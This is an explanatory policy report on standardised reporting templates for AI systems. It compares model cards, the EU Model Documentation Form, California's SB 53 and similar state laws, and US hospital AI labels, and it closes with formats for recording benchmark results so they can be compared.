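# Standardised reporting templates for AI systems: can one format fit all, and does disclosure harm competition?

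## What a reporting template is and why it is disputed

A reporting template is a set of items that a developer fills in about an AI model or system, with or without a fixed layout. An item that calls for one kind of answer, such as a release date or the number of questions in a test, is called a field. The model is the trained program, and the system is the product built around it, including its interface, filters and tools. Researchers proposed the first widely known templates for AI in 2018 as voluntary formats. Since then, the European Union and several American states have passed laws requiring developers of powerful models to report on them. Critics commonly object that AI systems differ too much for one format and that disclosure harms competition.

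### Two entries from a real template

Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can use the EU's *Model Documentation Form* to meet their documentation duties under the AI Act. Even for the release date, the form's drafters had to decide which release counts. The provider enters the date it first released the model through any channel and, in a neighbouring field, the date the model came onto the EU market. The AI Office (the European Commission's supervisor for such models), national authorities, and downstream providers (firms that build their own products on the model) are entitled to both dates.

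Another field is for the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on a chip. The provider gives the AI Office this number to at least two significant figures, for example 2.4 × 10²⁵. National authorities receive only the order of magnitude, and downstream providers do not receive the number at all. Until the Commission sets a common way to measure computation, the provider also describes how it calculated the number.

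A template can standardise the items, so that every developer has to give some figure for computation. It can standardise the layout and units, so that developers present their figures in the same form. It can also standardise the method used to produce the figures, but the computation field does not do this. One firm might count its abandoned trial runs and another only its final run, and the two figures would still look alike. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, make a similar distinction, drawing on their years in corporate sustainability reporting. They use "comparability" for standard topics and formats, and "consistency" for uniform methods and reporting boundaries from year to year. STREAM, a voluntary standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, falls between the two because it lets developers choose a method but lists the details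 of it that they should report.

The choice of items in a template matters as much as their form. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) covers public registers where government bodies list the algorithmic systems they use. Citizens can hold an agency to account much more easily when its register has fields for procurement, human involvement and routes of appeal than when it gives only names and short descriptions.

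Whoever designs a template must decide separately who will read the answers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats "what should be disclosed" and "to whom" as the two core issues of transparency policy. It often favours disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice harms first. EU law sets different duties for different readers, which the law firm Kennedys summarises as technical documentation for the AI Office, the information that downstream providers need for integration, and a published summary of the training content. Under the form's terms, downstream providers receive their information without asking, whereas regulators must request theirs, state a legal basis and purpose, and keep it confidential.

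These groups do not want the same report. As Allison-Hope and Wallace point out, some readers care about the model, some about the whole system and some about the company, and a table of test scores that helps a researcher or a customer is unlikely to mean much to an investor. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations of its own, and Allison-Hope counts it among his clients.)

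### From datasheets to model reports

The idea came from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet on its operating characteristics and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for the data on which developers train and test models. Their questions follow the life of a dataset, from the motive for creating it through collection and cleaning to distribution and maintenance. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and asked creators not to automate the process, since a large part of the purpose was to make people think about what they were collecting. Creators skip questions that do not apply, including whole blocks if the data do not relate to people.

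Later that year, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) did the same for trained models. It proposed a one- to two-page model card with nine headings, including intended use, metrics, training data and ethical considerations. The card centred on test results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and the paper gave two examples, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers and regulators would use the cards to compare models. But they also wrote that the sections "may be tailored" to the model and its context, which could make the cards harder to compare.

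Developers of large models still use the name "model card" but no longer keep to the original length. The model reports they publish with new models, which cover capabilities, tests and safeguards, are called "model cards" or "system cards", with no settled difference between the two. xAI calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) a model card in the second paragraph. Google DeepMind describes its cards as "simple, structured overviews" on its *Model cards* page and puts the full results of its safety tests in separate reports. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Meta issued a "Safety & Preparedness Report" for its Muse Spark model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a single model that differ in their safeguards. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's cards "giant doorstops" and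 finds OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 short on information by comparison.

Much of any such report consists of evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation doesn't establish whether its result is good enough. A safety case is meant to do this through a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to be open about their safety cases because these show how a company justifies its decisions.

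AI documentation varies widely in how it is organised. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. They found 947 different section names, with information on usage appearing under 97 labels, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Because the 100 cards came from many kinds of authors, these totals describe the habits of the whole field more than those of its leaders. The five leading developers also differed in emphasis. For instance, xAI concentrated on refusals and misuse, and Meta on environmental footprint and community governance.

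Voluntary reporting also lets developers decide when to publish a report. In 2025 Google said it would publish its fuller safety report once per model family, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", as Fortune reported. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers' openness each year, gave an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of that drop may be due to the new indicators and companies added in the 2025 edition.

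### The main instruments in late 2026

Legislators have since made parts of this practice compulsory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine bills, codes and proposals up to June 2026, found that at their core all nine have developers write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), and assess and mitigate the risks of their models. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, lets companies design these risk practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind them. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, though Illinois also requires a third-party evaluation. California's AB 2013 covers only training data.

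The EU's AI Act imposes transparency duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, but the code of practice that contains the documentation form is voluntary. The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency duties.

Some reporting efforts are not required by statute. According to CSIS, 20 companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. There are also research projects such as *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a common record that held 101,955 reported test results for 5,816 models by June 2026.

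| Instrument | Who fills it in | About what | Who reads it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet for datasets | Dataset creators | A dataset | Dataset users | Voluntary |
| Model card or system card | Developers | A model, sometimes with its safeguards | The public | Voluntary format |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Providers of general-purpose models | A model | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers | Voluntary form for a binding duty |
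| EU summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose models | Training content | The public | Binding |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Providers of the most advanced models | Systemic risks and their management | AI Office; the public in part | Voluntary route to a binding duty |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Safety framework and frontier models | The public and the state | Binding |
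| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Safety framework and frontier models | The public and the state | Law, signed December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Safety framework and frontier models | The public and the state | Law, approved by June 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | Training data | The public | Binding |
| Seoul commitments | 20 signatory companies | Safety framework | The public; trusted bodies in more detail | Voluntary |
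| STREAM | Developers | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Readers of model reports | Voluntary |
| *Evaluation Cards* | Researchers and contributors | Reported test results | The public | Voluntary |
| Public-sector AI registers | Government bodies | Systems in public use | The public | Varies by jurisdiction |

### The two objections

The 2018 model card gives one reason to doubt that a single format can fit all AI systems. It suits a smile detector well, with fields which cover the faces the developer used for testing, how errors vary with skin type, and the score at which the program classifies a face as smiling. A chat model has no single threshold of that kind and no closed list of tasks. The card has also become outdated. The scorecard that Mamirov and colleagues drew up in 2025 has lines for chemical and biological weapons, cyber risk, deception and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat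 a model's safeguards), none of which has its own field on the 2018 card. If a legislature had written that card into law, the form developers fill in today would cover skin type but not weapons. *Trust but Verify* describes the general danger that a government acting too early on a fast-moving technology may entrench policies that do not work.

Even the subject of a report varies from case to case. *TechOps* (2025), a set of templates for the AI Act, has separate forms for data, models and applications, because a developer usually documents a model without knowing everything that others will build on it. In its example, a firm takes an existing model that estimates skin properties, trains it further and puts it into a product that gives skincare advice. The firm then needs a new model document and an application document, both referring back to the original. A single form would have to cover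 the original model, the firm's version and the product.

Worse, on this view, a common format can mislead readers in ways a free one would not. Two numbers in neighbouring cells look comparable even when they come from very different tests, and developers who must fill in set boxes will tailor their answers to fit and leave out unusual findings that belong in none of them. Gebru and colleagues warned against treating their own questions as a checklist. CSIS infers from the commitments companies accept that they, too, prefer flexible frameworks, which leave room for their own products and business models. That preference is convenient for the companies, but this does not make the argument for flexibility wrong.

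The competition objection is that disclosure can give away a developer's lead over its rivals. Much of that lead comes from knowing which data to buy and how to clean them, which training steps to run in which order, and which design choices failed. A company can guard its model files, but it cannot make this knowledge secret again after publishing it. If the law requires publication, rivals, including those in countries with no such law, get for free what the company spent heavily to learn, and other companies have less reason to pay for similar research. Mitchell and colleagues recognised this problem at the start and wrote that their model-details section should not be read as a demand to reveal proprietary training techniques. Mamirov and colleagues list training methods, data sources and architecture as the advantages that detailed documentation can expose.

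Critics also point to the cost of thorough documentation, which takes dedicated teams to evaluate safety, trace data and track versions. A large developer can pay those salaries out of a large revenue, while a start-up with thirty employees may have to employ fewer people to build its product.

"Harm to competitors" can therefore mean three different things. A firm may lose out when rivals use what it discloses. Smaller firms may struggle with a reporting burden that the leaders hardly notice. Or firms may use the shared information to compete less, for example by watching each other's plans and easing off together, which harms customers. These problems need different remedies. Reporting confidentially to a regulator protects a firm's secrets but doesn't reduce the work for a start-up. Exempting small firms spares them that work, but large developers' secrets are still exposed. Bommasani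 and colleagues argue that greater transparency can also advance competition. They give the example of a data owner that licenses its material exclusively to one developer, an arrangement that outsiders can contest only if they know about it.

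## Fitting one reporting duty to different kinds of AI system

A single reporting duty can involve different questions for different AI systems. Tax returns already work this way, since everyone states a name and an income but only landlords fill in the pages on rent. The EU, California and the US health department have all written duties meant to suit more than one kind of system, but they differ considerably in how much they fix in advance.

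### Making one template stretch

The core of a template is the set of fields that developers must fill in for every system. A field belongs there if every developer can answer it and readers need the answer whatever the system does. Examples are the developer's name, the version, the release date and the intended uses. The number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data doesn't belong in the core, because an image generator learns mostly from pictures and a protein model from chains of amino acids.

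Further questions can go into modules that only certain systems need. "Datasheets for Datasets" (Gebru et al., 2018) uses a similar approach, letting creators skip blocks of questions when their data do not relate to people. It is harder to decide who fills in which module. A single chat product may also draw pictures and book flights, and if the modules follow product types, its developer can choose the type with the fewest questions. Modules based on features, such as generating images, acting through tools or handling biological sequences, leave less room for this because the developer has to complete one for each relevant feature.

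A template can also accommodate different kinds of AI system by making a single field conditional. In the EU's *Model Documentation Form*, providers that made their model by modifying or fine-tuning (further training) an existing general-purpose model list the original model, and all other providers write "N/A".

A range can replace an exact figure when a value is too sensitive or too uncertain to report precisely. The form has eight ranges for a model's size, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The AI Office gets the exact figure, while national authorities and downstream providers get only the range. Ranges lose information unevenly, however, since the form groups a model of 16 billion parameters with one of 49 billion but puts a model of 51 billion in a different range.

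An empty box can mean that the question does not apply, that the developer does not know the answer, or that it does not want to disclose it, and readers need to know which. The form handles this best in its field for training energy. A provider may enter "N/A" there if it cannot estimate the energy because a computing or hardware supplier has not given it critical information, but it must state what kind of information is missing. The form requires less in the field for required hardware, where a provider that offers its model only over the internet can enter "N/A" without explanation. This does little harm because readers can confirm the reason from the distribution fields.

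All these methods leave decisions to the developer. When a developer says a condition does not apply, someone has to check that claim, and checking gets harder as the template adds conditions.

### A fixed form: the EU's Model Documentation Form

The form is part of the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, signatories commit to documenting at least everything on the form, but they may use their own layout. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, according to the objectives in AGORA's archived copy, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025).

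Every item carries marks for its intended readers:

| Group | All three readers | AI Office and national authorities only | Other arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider's name, model name, both release dates, model dependencies | Evidence of authenticity | None |
| Model properties | Architecture, types of input and output | Design specifications | Maximum input and output sizes: AI Office and downstream providers. Parameters: exact for the AI Office, a range for the others |
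| Distribution and licences | None | Channels in the EU, with links and level of access; link to the licence | Channels and licence type open to downstream providers: downstream providers only. Extra assets, such as code or data: AI Office and downstream providers |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, kinds of system the model can go into | None | Means of integration, required hardware, required software: downstream providers only |
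| Training process | None | Main steps of training, reasons for key choices | None |
| Data | Types, provenance, curation | How the provider obtained and selected data, scope, measures against unsuitable sources, measures against bias | Number of data points: two significant figures for the AI Office, one for national authorities |
| Computation | None | Method of measurement | Training time and amount of computation: finer for the AI Office, coarser for national authorities |
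| Energy and running costs | None | Energy used in training, computation used to run the model, both methods of measurement | None |

Downstream providers get the information they need to build on a model, but nothing on computation or energy. They also get a description of how the model's provider curated its data, including how it filtered and cleaned it. This is more surprising, because developers consider such knowledge a competitive advantage and a customer may also be a rival. But the form requires only a general description, with a recommended length of 300 words.

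The form gives recommended lengths throughout, from 20 words for the architecture to 400 for the training process. The sample answer on training describes a model that starts from random values, learns to predict the next word in one pass over a large body of text, and then makes ten passes over data on human preferences. Because this answer is so general, a specialist would learn little from it, but it is easy to compare with another provider's and gives away few secrets.

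The form has no field for how well a model works, so a provider states how many data points it used for testing but not the results. For the most powerful models, a separate report under the code's safety and security chapter covers evaluations. Customers of other providers have to ask for this information. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, or to meet its own duties under the Act, a signatory must supply it within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. This is a sensible way to handle unusual systems, because the customer knows what it is building and can ask about things the form's drafters didn't anticipate. However, only customers who ask get answers, and two customers may get different ones.

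### The form on four systems

Four invented systems can illustrate where the form fits and where it does not, but they are not evidence about any product on the market.

The first is a chat model whose maker sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The second is an image generator with open weights, so anyone can download the trained model and run it. The third is a protein-design model, which proposes chains of amino acids that should fold into a desired shape. The fourth is an agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. A small travel firm offers it to customers to search for flights and book them, using a language model that the firm rents from another company and has not altered.

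The trial does not address whether the law would require each developer to fill in the form. The code's documentation measures do not apply to models released under a qualifying free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk, so the image generator might be exempt. A protein model may be too specialised to count as general-purpose. The travel firm is a downstream provider, so it receives answers from the form rather than writing them.

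| Field | Chat model | Image generator | Protein-design model | Travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Web address of the service | Hash (digital fingerprint) of the files | Hash of the files | Web address, which does not identify the rented model |
| Model dependencies | N/A | N/A, or the model it grew out of | N/A | N/A, despite total dependence |
| Inputs and outputs | Text | Text in, images out | "Other": sequences and structures | Text; no box for bookings or payments |
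| Parameters | Exact figure | Exact figure | Exact figure | Firm knows only the range |
| Required hardware | N/A | Graphics card and memory | Graphics card and memory | N/A |
| Number of data points | Tokens | Images | Sequences or structures | Firm does not know |
| Unsuitable data | Illegal content, personal data | Sexual images of children, intimate images without consent | Depends on what the provider thinks unsuitable | Firm does not know |
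| Training computation | Exact figure | Exact figure | Exact figure | Firm does not know |
| Important, but without a field | Test results, languages, standing instructions and filters | Test results, labels on AI-made images, ease of removing safeguards | Laboratory results, potential for harmful designs | Tools, spending limits, human approval, logs |

The form fits the chat model best because it was written with language models in mind, as its references to tokens and next-word prediction show. Even so, it leaves gaps. The training data's languages are listed in the scope field, which downstream providers do not receive. A Finnish company could read everything the form entitles it to and still have to ask whether the model works in Finnish. The maker's standing instructions to the model and the filters around it also shape each answer a customer sees, but the form has no field for them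 because it covers the model and not the product.

The form suits the image generator better than one might expect. The provider can count its data in images and its output in pixels, and the hardware field, which was empty for the chat model, holds information a user needs. The field on unsuitable data lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, two of the main worries about such systems. But downstream providers do not receive that answer, so a small company that builds a photo app on the downloaded model would have to request it. If the open-source exemption applies, the company has no right under the code to an answer.

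The protein model's developer can complete almost every field by using the "other" boxes and the free text, but the completed form could still be uninformative. For example, the field on unsuitable sources covers data that are unsuitable "considering the model's intended uses". If the intended use is designing medicines against viruses, sequences from dangerous viruses are suitable, and the developer can truthfully leave them out of its answer. A biologist would want to know whether the model could help to design a toxin and how many of its designs worked in a laboratory. The fields on size and computation are poor substitutes for this information, because a reader cannot tell from either figure which biological tasks the model can perform.

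The form does not work for the AI travel agent. The firm that provides the agent relies completely on another company's model but writes "N/A" under dependencies, since that field covers only models that a provider has modified or fine-tuned. Most of the other technical fields cover facts that the firm has no right to know, because the form's own rules do not require the model's owner to tell it the exact number of parameters, the number of data points or the amount of computation. The form also has no field for whether the agent can spend money without asking or who can stop it, which a traveller would like to know.

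Researchers have already drawn up something close to the missing module. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used public information and wrote to developers to record the components, uses and risk management of deployed agents in *The AI Agent Index*, which they describe as the first public database of its kind. Developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do and where people used them, but limited information about safety and risk management. The agents in that first edition are now old, and outsiders who compile a database cannot tell whether a developer never did a piece of work or did it and kept it private. A compulsory field that required a reason for every "N/A" could make this clear. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents under six headings, two of which, "autonomy & control" and "ecosystem interaction", have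 no counterpart on the EU form.

So the objection that AI systems differ too much for one format is only partly right. New types of data cause few problems, because a provider can name its own unit and tick "other". Problems arise when a hazard is specific to one field, as with proteins, or when the provider has to describe something other than a model. Modules could deal with both cases once someone writes them.

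### A list of contents: California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 lists what a transparency report must contain but sets no template, so developers decide how to write it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using computation above a very high threshold.

Every frontier developer must publish a report on its website by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Under the statute, the report contains:

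- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the types of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

Large frontier developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their safety frameworks. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the report as one of six main duties in the act. Others include promptly reporting serious safety incidents and, for large developers, publishing a framework and regularly sending risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer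 that fails to publish a required document, or makes materially false statements about its compliance, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Developers can meet SB 53's reporting duty by including the required items in a larger document, such as a model card or system card. This spares them a second report, which probably explains why the duty has caused so little upheaval. But readers must then find the items in documents that may run to hundreds of pages. Mamirov and colleagues found that model cards put the same information under many different headings, and SB 53 does not require developers to use a common one.

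The seven items for all frontier developers come close to a pure core, since any of the four invented systems could supply them, except that a protein model has no language to declare. But California's list looks universal partly because the law would rarely apply to such different systems. The image generator and the protein model would probably fall far below the computing threshold, and the travel firm has not trained a frontier model. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

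New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same computing threshold and combination of transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Most of New York's additions don't change the report itself. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and that the state's Department of Financial Services would house a new oversight office.

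Illinois made the larger change by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which neither of the other two states does. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, had complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify what companies report. It expected enforcement there to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An annual audit answers much of that complaint, but it does not make the reports more alike, since an auditor can confirm that two companies each followed their own framework even if the frameworks have little in common.

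The three laws are similar enough for one document to satisfy them all. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and, on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, released a governance framework designed to match the requirements of all three states. This weakens the complaint that state laws will burden companies with conflicting paperwork, at least for the report.

Nobody seems to have compared the first reports item by item, so there is little evidence of how much they differ. Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's bulky cards with OpenAI's thin one, all from this period, and the same statutory list applies to both companies. That is one blogger's judgement, but it is consistent with the law, which sets no length, unit or method for a summary of a risk assessment, so one company can write two paragraphs and another fifty pages.

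*Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Evidence from five companies is much more useful for that purpose if it can be combined, which the law's list of contents does not guarantee. California could still issue guidance on the items without changing them, and the paper counts the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices the state faces as it puts the law into practice.

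### A sector form: predictive tools in American hospitals

The American health department tried a narrower approach, asking detailed questions about one kind of tool in one industry. Its Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals and doctors use for patient records. Certification is voluntary for software companies. But National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that health care providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so few companies can do without certification.

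ONC's HTI-1 rule made labelling a condition of certification. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give its users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). A typical tool might warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital. The attributes covered the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and plans for maintenance and monitoring.

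HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some items that a general template would be unlikely to include. Developers had to state whether a tool used particular demographic data, health assessments, or social determinants of health (circumstances such as housing and income). They also had to describe its output, intended use and out-of-scope uses. All of this had to be in plain language and available to users on the screen or through a link.

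The drafters could be this specific because they knew what the tools were for. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter opposing the rule's withdrawal, describes a well-known 2019 case. Hospitals and insurers across the country used an algorithm to pick out patients who needed intensive care management, and it chose far fewer Black patients than it should have. The algorithm treated past health costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients often had less access to care, so they had cost less and appeared healthier than they were. A field describing the output and the data behind it would have given a hospital a reason to ask whether costs were a fair measure of illness, though it would not have exposed the bias on its own.

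Even the item on funding is useful. Nonalgorithmic cites WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether patients may have certain treatments. Part of the vendors' pay comes from the savings on denied requests. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The payment terms do not prove that the vendors set their systems to refuse too often, but a hospital or patient would want to know those terms before relying on such a system.

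In December 2025, less than a year after the duty began, ONC proposed to abolish the source attributes requirement as part of a deregulatory rule named HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. After objections, the final rule of 28 October 2026 removed only 14, but it still abolished the source attributes requirement. From 28 December 2026, developers no longer have to supply the attributes or carry out the risk management that HTI-1 required for predictive tools.

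According to California's letter, ONC gave four reasons for the proposal: clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information, the expected benefits had not appeared, other technology companies in health care did not face the same duty, and removing the duty would encourage innovation. ONC went further on the first point, claiming there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened or changed a source attribute.

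The dispute over clinicians depends on who the label was for. Nonalgorithmic concedes ONC's point that a nurse on a night shift will not study a tool's validation data. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters wrote that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. ONC's claim also covers administrators, but it rests on a lack of public evidence, and a purchasing committee that reads a label has no particular reason to say so publicly.

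California's own evidence has a similar weakness. Hospitals told the state that they relied on vendors' assurances about bias and could not see how the tools worked. The state began that inquiry in August 2022, more than two years before the labels became compulsory, so the answers are better evidence that hospitals needed information than that the labels provided it. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a partnership of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of members thought transparency important, though members of such a body were likely to agree. Stronger evidence is that 36 health systems adopted the coalition's own model cards, which took some effort.

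ONC's remaining arguments repeat the competition objection. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that fewer requirements will lower the barriers to entering the market and give hospitals more choice. The department expects the whole rule, of which the labels are one part, to save $1.55 billion. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that ONC's own analysis assumes developers will invest the savings instead of cutting prices, so customers should not expect much of the money.

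Someone still has to check each tool, and hospitals and clinicians objected that this burden would move to them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). A developer used to write a single label for all its customers, but now each customer may have to negotiate for the same facts. A large hospital group can put the 31 attributes into its purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. Such hospitals had already spent heavily to comply with HTI-1, according to NRHA, a rural health association. The rule may therefore help small software companies while harming small hospitals.

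ONC's argument about uneven coverage was stronger. The duty applied only to certified record software, so a company that sold a similar tool outside such software did not have to provide a label. This was unfair to the certified firms, but extending the duty to their competitors would have fixed the problem as well as abolishing the duty did. ONC has indicated that it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6.

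### Comparability, coverage and upkeep

The EU form offers the most comparable answers because it fixes units, ranges and even the approximate length of many entries, but few people can use them. The AI Office may request only the items it strictly needs for its tasks, while a downstream provider sees the answers for models it is considering using. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document but does not require them to. California's reports are less uniform, but anyone can read them, so a determined researcher could compile a comparison, although the law doesn't provide one. A sector form is most useful to a buyer with a narrow choice. For example, a hospital choosing between two sepsis alerts needs to know how each performed on patients like its own, which a general template will never have a field for.

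The three designs have different gaps in coverage. The EU form applies to a wide range of models but covers only the model itself, so it provides little information about agents. SB 53 lets a company describe anything it considers relevant, but it binds only a few companies. The health rule required the most detail but had the narrowest coverage. If other sectors copied it, a developer whose model served hospitals, banks and schools could face three overlapping forms, each with its own definition of training data.

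Both the answers and the questions in a reporting template go out of date. The EU code handles the answers well. Signatories must revise their documentation when a model changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market, which would let an investigator see what a provider had claimed at the time of an accident. The questions are harder to keep current because adding a field requires amending the code. If a rule only lists what a report must contain, a developer can report on a new hazard the week it appears. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency for this reason, as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a list also lets a developer drop a topic that has become embarrassing, as long as the list doesn't require it.

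The health rule shows a different risk. A single agency could write very precise questions without going back to the legislature, but it could also withdraw them less than two years after they came into force. Precision also makes a form easier to attack, because critics can add up the cost of completing each field, while the benefits depend on readers whose use of the answers may go unrecorded.

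These weaknesses are a reason to divide the work between legislatures and technical bodies. A legislature could set a short public core much like California's seven items, which are unlikely to become outdated quickly. Technical bodies could then maintain the modules, tie them to features such as tool use or biological design, and drop questions whose answers nobody reads. Someone would still have to settle developers' disputes over which modules applied to them. But the travel firm could at last give a useful answer by filling in the core and a module on agents, with its spending limits and its rules for human approval. It would refer readers to the rented model's own report for the rest.

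## Recording test results so that they can be compared

The EU form has no field for test results, and California lets large developers summarise theirs however they like. Readers who want to compare two models therefore tend to rely on published benchmark scores. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. People usually report the result as a model name, a benchmark name and a number, which leaves out much of what determines the number.

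### One model, one benchmark, two scores

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early language model from Meta. Published results give the model scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Both scores were valid, but they came from different harnesses, the programs that put a benchmark's questions to a model and mark its answers. HELM produced the higher score and lm-eval-harness the lower one.

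A harness can check whether the text a model writes matches the answer key, or it can count the option to which the model gives the highest probability as the answer. Batzner and colleagues' software reads written answers from HELM's logs but picks the most probable option from lm-eval-harness's logs. A model may give the right option the highest probability but write a rambling sentence that the harness marks as wrong, and the reverse can also happen. Such differences probably explain at least part of the 14.9-point gap.

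With a field for the harness and its version, readers could have seen that the two scores were not comparable. The prompt template and generation settings would have helped them work out why the scores differed. Without those fields, readers had to wait for Hugging Face to explain the discrepancy in a blog post.

With agents, even the ranking of two models can depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. The model's name doesn't identify the scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in the Claude Code scaffold and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%. In the CORE-Agent scaffold, Opus 4.1 scored higher, with 51.1% compared with 42.2% for Opus 4.5.

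### What a fuller record contains

Every Eval Ever is a shared format for test results, with a public repository of records in that format. Each record covers one test run of one model and has five blocks.

In the source block, contributors to the repository state whether they copied the result from a paper or leaderboard or took it from a test run, and whether the tester was the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor. The record's creation date is compulsory, but the date of the test is optional, so a score copied this year from an old paper may have no test date.

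The model block lists the developer, the model's name and how the tester accessed the model, which can be through a hosted service, such as OpenAI's, or an inference engine running on the tester's own machines. The access method matters because the same trained model can give different results through different providers or engine versions.

The generation settings include temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of an answer. If the length limit is too low, an answer may be cut off before the model reaches its conclusion. For agents, this block can also list the available tools and the limits on the run. Contributors leave out any setting they don't know, and the software does not insert a default, because that would make a guess look like a fact.

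The results block records each score and how to interpret it, including the range of possible scores and whether a lower one is better. For example, a score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test that measures the share of problems solved.

A metric's name can be ambiguous as well. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. To calculate it, a tester adds up the model's prediction loss *L* over the whole text, divides by the text's length *N*, and takes the exponential, exp(*L*/*N*). Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words. A text has fewer words than tokens, so dividing by words gives a higher figure. With the same total loss, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Researchers use perplexity to check how much compression degrades a model. Comparing the original's per-token figure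 with the compressed version's per-word figure would suggest serious damage even if there was none.

The last block is an optional file with one entry for each question or task. Each entry contains the prompt, the reference answer, the score and how the software extracted the model's answer. An entry for a single question stores one output. An entry for a conversation stores the messages in order, and an entry for an agent run also stores each tool call and its result. Entries for single questions cannot contain a list of messages, while the other two types must have one, so analysts know where to look. For the invented travel agent from the previous section, this file could show whether the agent tried to pay before the customer had approved the booking.

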